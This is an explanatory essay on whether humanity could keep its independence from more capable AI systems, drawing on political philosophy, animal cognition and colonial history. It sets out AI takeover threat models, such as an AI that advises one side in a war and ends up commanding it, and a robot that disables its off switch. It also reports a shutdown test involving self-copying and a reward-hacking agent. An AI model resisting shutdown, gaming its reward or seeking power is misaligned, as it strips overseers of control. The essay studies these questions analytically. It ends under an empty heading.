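# Could humanity keep its independence from more powerful non-human agents?

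## What would it mean for humanity to be dominated?

Humans are the most powerful species on Earth. Whether a forest, a river or a herd of elephants survives depends largely on what people decide. That position may not last. Companies are building ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some companies openly aim to build superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An extraterrestrial civilisation could also be more powerful than humanity, though nobody has found one. An important difference is that people build AI systems and still supply their electricity, chips and repairs, while an alien civilisation would have developed without human help.

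The question is whether the weaker side can avoid falling under the stronger side's rule, by what means, and for how long. This is different from asking whether machines would kill everyone. A stronger power might do that, or it might make people poorer or sicker but leave them in charge of what remained. It might also keep people alive and comfortable while taking away their independence, which is a civilisation's lasting ability to set its own course and reverse its own decisions. Extinction, material harm and loss of independence can occur together, but an argument that one will happen often gives no reason to expect the others.

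### The slave with a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. On his account, one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make, even if it never uses that capacity. His central example is a slave whose good-natured master never interferes with anything he wants to do. On the view of freedom that philosophers call negative or liberal, this slave is free because nobody interferes with him. Pettit finds that absurd, because the slave lives by his master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

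The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes the same idea as the familiar feeling that your welfare depends on someone else's decision and that you have no recourse, whether by force, through the law or even through mutual friends. "Republicanism" here is an old tradition in political thought, unrelated to the American party. Its modern followers treat freedom from arbitrary power as the most important political value, according to the encyclopedia's current entry.

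Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". A master who resolves to be kind has not freed anybody, because he can change his mind. Only an outside check counts as control, such as a court that would punish him.

Liberals reply that anyone under a master's power runs a real risk of interference, so the ordinary liberal account already counts him as less free, and a kind master is a problem only to the extent that he might turn unkind. The liberal view and the one it answers may disagree about a single slave with a placid owner, but they nearly agree about a civilisation under a stronger power. Over centuries, even a small yearly chance that the power will change its mind adds up to a large one, so on either view people have reason to want a check on it.

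Applied to a whole civilisation, domination means being subject to another agent's power to interfere at will, whether or not the agent uses that power. By this definition, even a benevolent ruler dominates. A dominated civilisation has lost its independence even when it is left alone, because its decisions stand only as long as the stronger agent allows them to.

Some other harms fall outside the definition. An epidemic can kill millions without dominating anyone, because a virus has no will to impose. Extinction would leave no one to dominate, and it is also much harder to cause than a disaster. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a catastrophe that killed billions would still not be extinction if anyone survived, and that an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why scattered populations with different needs would all fail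 to adapt.

People can depend on an agent without being dominated by it. Everyone in a city depends on the water company, but the city can fine the company, sue it or replace it. Delegation is similar. An airline passenger lets the pilot make the decisions, but only until the flight ends. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people often hand over decisions while keeping the means to change the aims, the rules and the person in charge. Whether people are dominated depends on whether they can take those decisions back. They can be dominated even if they consented at the start, just as a man who freely sells himself into slavery still has a master.

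### Losing control and losing influence

Writers on AI discuss loss of control more often than domination. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human authority and that regaining this authority is impossible or extremely difficult. If a program ignores a stop command but an engineer unplugs it ten minutes later, humans have not lost control in this sense.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control. Most of the definitions they survey concern whether human overseers can constrain what an AI does. They instead define what it means for people to be in control, which is being able to "set and get goals". People must be able to choose aims that are achievable but not inevitable, and then achieve them reliably. Power over other things helps with this but does not guarantee it.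 In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook stays hungry.

Their account of control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and later change them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, which includes acting often enough and soon enough as well as being strong enough. And the parts of the system through which they act must have reasonably compatible aims. They can lose control if any one of these requirements isn't met.

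Under this broader definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, a possibility the narrower definitions leave out. If AI systems disrupted the food supply severely enough, humanity could no longer get something it badly wants, even if nothing else had taken control. This wouldn't require a superintelligence. Chin and colleagues think the potential for losses of control in their sense has existed for a long time.

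Loss of control is a broad concept, which is a drawback here, since a traveller also loses a little control when a faulty program cancels a booking. Chin and colleagues answer that control comes in levels, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. The concern for a civilisation is the top level, the ability to set and reset its own goals, where control is very close to independence. They also mention an objection from writers who say that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. That seems right about the whole course of history, which nobody has ever steered, but people do seem to have had more modest control, such as the ability to repeal a law or close a factory.

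Disempowerment is the loss of effective influence over the future by people who may still be alive and well fed. Domination is one way to get there. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose account Chin and colleagues summarise, adds incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to obtain desirable things, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. (Bales uses "domination" for cases in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, which is narrower than Pettit's sense.)

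In a hypothetical rich country some decades from now, AI systems run the power grid, the hospitals, the tax office and most firms, and they run them well. Incomes have doubled, nobody goes hungry, and there is still an election every four years. Parliament handed over each task for a good reason, usually that the machine made fewer mistakes. Voters then elect a government that has promised to take the hospitals back, and it passes a law to do so. But the ministers discover that no living doctor has run a ward without the system, that their own officials get all their figures from it, and that a month's interruption would kill thousands of patients. The law remains on the books, but the AI system continues to run the hospitals.

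These people are prosperous but disempowered. Whether anything dominates them depends on whether the systems could overrule them at will, or whether no one can control events anymore.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar route, on which each transfer of authority is reasonable but the transfers together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. They classify an outcome as permanent human disempowerment only if humanity loses its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and also loses, for good, every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence alone does not qualify, nor does a temporary loss of influence. If the country in the example trained a new generation of doctors and recovered its hospitals after thirty years, it would have had a long and possibly dangerous lapse, but not permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish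 how little influence people have at a given moment from how likely they are never to regain it, so having little influence now does not establish that the loss is likely to be permanent.

Requiring that domination be permanent keeps ordinary office automation from counting as a catastrophe. The requirement is hard to apply, though, because people living through a loss of control cannot tell whether it is permanent. Even thirty years without recovery would not prove that recovery is impossible. People can, however, check whether the means of regaining control still exist and whether anyone has tried them recently.

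### From Butler to Good

The worry that machines could dominate humanity predates the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, at least partly in jest. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the giant steamship in far less time than animals and plants had taken to develop. He concluded that people were "creating our own successors" and would in time become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

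Butler thought that people would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than they were in their wild state. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they needed people to feed, repair and build them. These machines would be like Pettit's kind master. Butler also saw that this argument might fail, because the machines would depend completely on people only until they could reproduce themselves, and human inventors were helping them towards that. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, it would show that people's servitude had already begun.

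Butler's reason for expecting kindness is close to what is now called leverage, which is what a party can withhold from another, or the loss it can impose, if the two fail to agree. The only plumber in a village has a lot of leverage on the night the pipes freeze. But being depended on is not enough to give a party leverage, as Butler's own comparison with livestock shows. Farmers depend on their sheep, but the sheep cannot withhold their wool, so they get whatever treatment suits the farmer.

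The value of leverage depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. Suppose a woman offers her old car to a neighbour and they cannot agree on a price. She still has the car, and he goes on taking the bus. If a second buyer is waiting, she loses almost nothing when the deal fails, so she can hold out for more. While machines cannot build or repair themselves, they would eventually stop working after a break with humanity. Once they can, a break may leave them no worse off.

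The British mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea nearly ninety years later in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, he thought, they would take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing wrote that even if people could keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing therefore thought that humanity would lose standing even if it kept its authority.

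Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, doubted that the switch would be much use. The learning programs of his day could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used this as evidence that people may not always be able to interfere with what they make. A machine may act so fast that its owners understand what it is doing only after it has finished, so they might have a working switch and not know when to press it. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

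Wiener also used slavery to show how a subordinate can dominate a master. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought that no one could have both in full. A clever Greek slave must often have dominated the actions of the duller Roman who owned him. The Roman had the legal title but the Greek had the influence, roughly as with the ministers and their hospitals. Wiener did not think machines were close to this point, and he expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time.

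Wiener's best-known warning is that if people start a machine they cannot stop in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. The degree to which an AI system's aims match what humans want is now called alignment. A babysitter who is told to keep the children quiet and feeds them sweets until midnight has followed the instruction but is badly aligned with the parents. Good alignment would make a stronger power kind, but on Pettit's view it would not by itself stop that power from dominating people.

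The British statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would be learning how to control the machine from the machine itself.

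Good's argument is about intelligence, the ability to solve problems, rather than power, the ability to bring about what one wants, even against resistance. People often have one without the other, and the cleverest person in an office may not control its budget. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that, similarly, an AI system may excel at mathematics or software engineering but have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. Its effect on the world also depends on how far it can act without approval, what it has access to, how long it keeps running and how well it plans for what others will do. Even a narrow skill can matter a great deal if it works through a powerful interface or feeds into a critical decision.

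## Does greater intelligence give one species power over another?

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but whether any wild gorillas are left in a hundred years depends mostly on what people do. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. If that is right, building machines more intelligent than people looks risky. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably be wishing they had not. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines more intelligent than they are.

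In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) used the same comparison to challenge people who think they could simply switch a dangerous machine off. He asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had never "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

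A fuller version comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across the board.) With the comparison to other animals written out as a premise, it goes:

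1. Humans control what happens to other animals chiefly because humans are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
3. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
4. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
5. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo defends the last line separately because it doesn't follow from the others. He claims only that there is a significant chance all this will happen unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

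Whether humanity would lose its independence depends mostly on whether greater intelligence brings power. If highly intelligent machines had no power over people, their goals wouldn't matter much. A conflict between their goals and ours affects whether people would die or become poorer, but it matters less for independence, because an agent can dominate people even if it treats them kindly.

Some definitions of intelligence make its link to power look more certain than it is. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) explains that AI researchers have generally called a machine intelligent to the extent that they can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. If intelligence and power both mean getting what one wants, it is not surprising that they go together. Ngo defines intelligence more narrowly,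 as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He explained to a commenter that the word "cognitive" keeps an agent from counting as more intelligent merely because it is stronger. Under his definition, "intelligence brings power" is a factual claim that might be false.

### What made humans powerful

Among most animals, intelligence does not bring control over other species. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that elephants do not rule gnats and do not obviously have more control over their environment than gnats do. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), of which Grace is the main author, adds that a calculator is better at sums than any human but has no power over anyone. Humans are the one clear case of a species whose mental abilities give it power over other species, so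 the argument that greater intelligence brings such power generalises from a single example.

Bostrom finds this example telling because humans and the other apes differ so little biologically. Only about 250,000 generations have passed since they had a common ancestor, which is too few for evolution to build complicated new mechanisms. So a handful of fairly minor changes to the brain must explain how one lineage went from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles.

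Those changes may have mattered mainly because they made people better at learning from one another. Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden food or choosing a tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On social problems, such as copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. The testers were human, which probably helped the children. The children also had most of their mental growth ahead of them, so adult humans may still be better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning.

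*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean et al., 2012) tested whether groups could build on their members' discoveries, using a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the final stage. In five of eight small groups of three- and four-year-old children, at least two members reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied one another and shared their prizes, while the chimpanzees mostly worked for themselves.

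Cumulative culture is the accumulation of such discoveries over generations. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has inherited what millions of people worked out before him, and he can cooperate with millions of strangers through banks and the internet, whereas chimpanzees live in communities of at most a couple of hundred. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people had little effect on gorillas, even though their brains were much like ours.

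Individual intelligence therefore seems to have been necessary for human power but far from sufficient. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. A company can also copy a trained system thousands of times, whereas each new human has to learn from the beginning. But a machine that gets its power by taking part in human society relies on access that people can refuse, while gorillas had no comparable access to refuse humans.

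### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals look like a closer comparison, since they were also human. They disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans there for thousands of years. The two groups also had children together, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA.

Researchers disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. Some think modern humans outcompeted them through better tools or wider social networks. But Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, and *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reviewed the archaeological record and found no good support for the view that they were mentally inferior. Other researchers point to unstable climate or disease. *Inbreeding, Allee Effects and Stochasticity Might Be Sufficient to Account for Neanderthal Extinction* (Vaesen and colleagues, 2019) modelled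 small populations over 10,000 years and found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and chance might have been enough to cause their extinction, without any competition from modern humans.

Modern humans did not always replace Neanderthals. Modern humans lived in the Near East roughly 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals occupied the region after them. The Neanderthals are therefore not a safe example of greater intelligence defeating lesser. If modern humans did cause their extinction, they could have done so without a war, because a slightly lower birth rate over a few thousand years is enough to end a population.

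### How much power does intelligence buy?

Within human society, too, the cleverest people are not in charge. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She doubts that humans are too alike for the comparison to show much, because in chess the gap between the best and worst human players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. But a chess champion still has only one body and 24 hours in a day, so her evidence is much more relevant to a machine somewhat cleverer than a person than to thousands of copies of a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything.

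Grace makes a similar point about technology. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. A machine that is more capable than any individual may still be far less capable than a whole society. Grace accepts that this depends on how much AI there is. She thinks AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could.

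Grace's most awkward question for the argument concerns companies. A large corporation can do things that no individual can, pursues aims that clearly differ from humanity's, and seeks power. This causes problems, but people have more or less kept corporations under control, perhaps because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or resign. Grace's opponents might find this explanation convincing, but it implies that power depends on who has to cooperate, which the comparison with gorillas leaves out.

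In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their case on the distinction between capability and power. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that humans owe theirs more to tools and knowledge than to raw intelligence. They consider the usual conception of "superintelligent" AI incoherent. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

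The distinction is sound and fits the evidence from apes. But people often hand power to a system because it is capable, as the hypothetical parliament did with its hospitals. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right to predict that people will stay in control, but that would be because of what people and institutions choose to do, not because machine intelligence is limited.

### Gorillas did not build humans

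Gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved and did not control their food supply. AI developers, by contrast, choose what their systems learn from and which behaviour to reward. They can test a system before releasing it and retrain it if they dislike the results. Other people own the power stations and chip factories that these systems need.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) writes in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* that without human cooperation even a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent machine that designs a faster chip to run on. To make the chip, it would need a fabrication plant, a great deal of energy and materials from all over the world.

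These are large advantages, and we can't learn from the history of apes how a species fares when it designs its own successor. Russell, who named the gorilla problem, thinks good design could solve it. In his 2016 article, he proposes machines that aim to satisfy human values but are uncertain what those values are. Such a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because people would use the switch only to stop it from doing something they didn't want.

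Still, choosing a machine's traits is hard. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. Owning the machine's supplies also helps only as long as people can cut them off without seriously harming themselves. Bostrom asks where the internet's off switch is, and Butler foresaw that machines would need people only until they could reproduce themselves. Some of Pinker's reassurance is also out of date. He wrote that he knew of no projects to build an AGI, but several companies now openly pursue one.

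### Intelligence without ambition

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both, they say, because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain social rank and produce offspring. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who are no more intelligent, fight for mates. Pinker agrees that being smart is different from wanting something, and compares the fear of conquering machines to a fear that jet planes will start carrying off cattle because they fly better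 than eagles.

Intelligence doesn't produce a lust for power, but one species can dominate another without it. People never had a lust for power over gorillas. They wanted timber, farmland and minerals, and the gorillas lived where those things were. Today there are a little over a thousand mountain gorillas, more than there were a few decades ago, because people decided to protect them. The gorillas are still dominated in Pettit's sense, because their recovery lasts only as long as people want it to.

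Even a machine with no instinct for power may have a reason to seek it. Russell gives the example of a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, energy and computing power, which are useful for curing cancer, winning a war or making paper clips. Writers on AI use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful.

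Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) recounts how the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a test in which a chatbot faced shutdown, and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". But when the magazine asked him whether the chatbot Claude had a survival instinct, he answered in terms of subgoals instead. The researchers who ran the test had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered, and had explained how it could copy itself. The test illustrates how self-preservation can follow from an overriding goal, but it is poor evidence that machines have such goals when nobody supplies them.

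Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but he denies that this shows what agents will do. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that machines would pursue power, and would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. As evidence that machines can weigh competing aims, he reports that a chatbot, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is fairly weak evidence, because what a chatbot writes about a hypothetical case may differ from what an agent does with a real task and real access.

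In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. They define a state's power, roughly, as the most reward the agent could expect to collect from there on, averaged over the possible ways of assigning rewards to states. They then shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. If one state offers all the options of another and some more, it is the more powerful of the two in at least as many shufflings as it is the less powerful. Shutdown offers no options, because a machine that is off stays off. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any one of four states with different rewards, one of which is shutdown. Shutdown is the best choice in only a quarter of the shufflings, so the agent avoids it in the rest.

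Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, whatever it would have done had its rewards been shuffled. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the machine does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. Either people could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems too easy, or counting states is a bad way to predict behaviour. This seems to me a serious problem for the theorem. A defender might admit that but reply that the coffee robot example doesn't depend on the theorem.

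*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a defence that does not depend on counting goals. Switching a machine off too early hinders any goal that takes time to achieve, so the human power to do so is a disadvantage to the machine whatever that goal is. The paper concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction", because it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

The strength of the incentive to take power depends largely on how hard taking it would be. Grace would like some good romance in her life, and she grants that taking over the universe would probably help if it took no effort. But it would take so much effort and so many resources that it isn't worth considering for that goal, or for almost any other human goal. It would be easier for a superintelligence, but nobody knows whether it would be easy enough to be the best option. In *Will artificial agents pursue power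 by default?*, Tarsney (2025) similarly finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but thinks it may predict little in general and more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The sceptics' point about motives therefore becomes less reassuring as machines become stronger.

Ngo is least confident in the premise that AI systems will be agents with large-scale goals. He concedes that human success also took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and that his reasoning about machine goals may lean too much on the human case. He still thinks the argument deserves serious work, and borrows a comparison from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people would prepare even if they doubted the message and had no idea whether the aliens were hostile. Despite her objections, Grace also considers the risk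 a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely. The fate of the gorillas is a reason to worry about creating something more capable than ourselves, but it doesn't show how machines that people own and supply with power would come to rule them, or how likely that is.

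## How have weaker peoples and states kept their independence?

Encounters between human societies are a closer comparison than encounters between species, because the weaker side could bargain, buy weapons and look for allies. Many weaker societies lost their independence anyway, some to invaders they vastly outnumbered.

### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, compared three conquests from the early sixteenth century to find out whether a small force needs an overwhelming advantage to take over a much larger society.

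Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the city, where Cortés took him hostage and gave orders through him. In 1520 the city rebelled and drove out the Spaniards, who lost many men and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The next year, about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors attacked the capital. After the city fell, the Spaniards broke the treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

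Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with only 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor, Atahualpa, a peaceful meeting, then ambushed him and held him hostage. After killing him, the Spaniards ruled mainly through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. The Spaniards did not fully control the region until 1572.

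In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He wanted to take the ports that controlled trade, rather than conquer whole empires. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca, on the sea route to China, in 1511. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but this overstates his success, because his attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year.

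Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. Steel armour, horses and guns helped Cortés a great deal, but armoured men still died in battle, and some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they knew the country far better than he did.

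He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had no experience of such visitors. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. So an AI system might not need superweapons, or more resources than the rest of the world combined. It could advise one side in a human conflict and end up commanding that side after it wins.

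### What historians dispute

Native allies made up nearly all of the army in the Spanish conquest, though the popular story credits a few hundred Spaniards with toppling an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall argues that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Kokotajlo agrees that local allies were crucial. But if Restall is right, the conquest was more a case of one large coalition beating another than of a small force beating a large one, and a small group within the winning coalition then took control.

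Regional custom helps explain why the allies let that happen. A victorious city normally taxed its subjects but left their politics, religion and economy alone, according to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). The Tlaxcaltecs had reason to expect something similar from Spain, which was instead beginning to impose direct rule. They got better terms than most. For the rest of the century they pressed for partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic", and they wrote histories that stressed that they had always been loyal. But Tlaxcala, which had defended its independence from the Aztecs, now had to ask the Spanish king for its privileges.

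Disease is the other common explanation. Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests. He replied that Cortés had got a long way before smallpox struck, that it killed his allies as well, and that it played no part in Albuquerque's success. This is a reasonable answer about the battles, but it is less convincing about the next hundred years, when, as he accepts, depopulation left native societies much less able to compete with settlers.

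The argument therefore depends heavily on Albuquerque's campaign, which may not be strong enough evidence for it. In *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. He says they deferred to the strong states of Asia and Africa, and came to dominate the sea largely because those states cared little about it. A StrategyPage review of the book, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, adds that before about 1800 the European powers built notable land empires only in the Americas and held mostly small coastal footholds elsewhere. The Portuguese took Malacca but did not come close to ruling China or Persia.

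Kokotajlo also says that although the conquistadors had only a few successes, they didn't have many failures either. Their failure to conquer the Mapuche of southern Chile is an important exception. The Mapuche had no emperor for the Spaniards to kidnap, they quickly learned to fight on horseback, and after a great uprising in 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of most of their land. They stayed independent until the Chilean army conquered them in the 1880s.

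### Ethiopia, Siam and Japan

By the late nineteenth century, European states had a much larger military advantage and had colonised most of Africa and much of Asia. Ethiopia, Siam (now Thailand) and Japan stayed independent, each in a different way.

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought rifles and artillery from several European countries, including Italy. In 1889 he signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to deal with other powers through Italy, but the Italian text required him to, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate. He rejected the treaty, and Italy invaded. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, an Ethiopian army of perhaps 100,000 defeated an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. Italy was the stronger state, but it was fighting far from home against a larger army with plenty of modern guns.

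Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence. Menelik let Italy keep Eritrea, and with it the coast. He had also paid for his weapons partly with the wealth of southern peoples he had himself conquered. The victory kept Ethiopia independent for almost forty years. In 1935 Italy attacked again, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.

Siam made concessions to keep its independence. A treaty with Britain in 1855 capped its import duties at 3% and put British subjects under their own consul rather than Siamese courts, and other powers soon got similar terms. In 1893, after French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, Siam surrendered its territory east of the Mekong, which is most of modern Laos. It later gave up land in Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain, and no one consulted the people living in any of the ceded territories.

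Siam also lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and neither empire wanted the other on its border. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of Siam's central river valley. Siam survived but lost territory, and it did not regain full control of its courts and tariffs until the late 1930s.

Japan adopted the stronger side's methods. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and it had to accept treaties much like Siam's. In 1868 reformers overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, in the emperor's name. They abolished the lords' domains, ended the privileges of the samurai and conscripted commoners. They hired foreign engineers and officers and sent officials abroad to study. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and by 1911 it had got rid of the unequal treaties.

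Japan gave up much of its old society to do this. In 1877 thousands of samurai rebelled against the changes, and the new conscript army crushed them. Japan had feared being taken over by foreign powers, but it began to take over its own neighbours, seizing Taiwan in 1895 and annexing Korea in 1910. It kept its independence, but the foreign threat largely determined what sort of country it became.

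### Which states disappeared

We can't infer from three survivors how often weaker states survive. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) was the first systematic study of why states disappear. Political scientists use "state death" to mean the formal loss of control over foreign policy (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, *When States Die*, 2012). It is therefore much closer to loss of independence than to extinction. All of a state's citizens can survive its death, although forced migration or famine may follow.

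Fazal used event history analysis, a statistical method for estimating how a state's circumstances affect its risk of dying over time. After taking account of power, alliances and the changes after the Second World War, she found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Siam was lucky that its two neighbours did reach an agreement. Fazal also found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival, and that almost no states died through conquest and occupation after 1945.

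Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer exist, according to a review quoted by the publisher of Fazal's book *State Death*. Knowt's study notes on her earlier article, *State Death in the International System*, count 50 deaths among 202 states. This rate is lower at least partly because it also covers the many states founded since 1816, some of them in decades when conquest was rare. Both figures may understate how badly weak societies did. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, describing a newer book by Lemke, notes that earlier research did not consider groups that controlled territory without foreign recognition. Many of the peoples whom Europeans colonised would have been in that position.

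The weak finding on power is encouraging, but it doesn't show that power is harmless. A small state may last because no one wants its land, or because a large neighbour protects it.

### How often the weaker side wins

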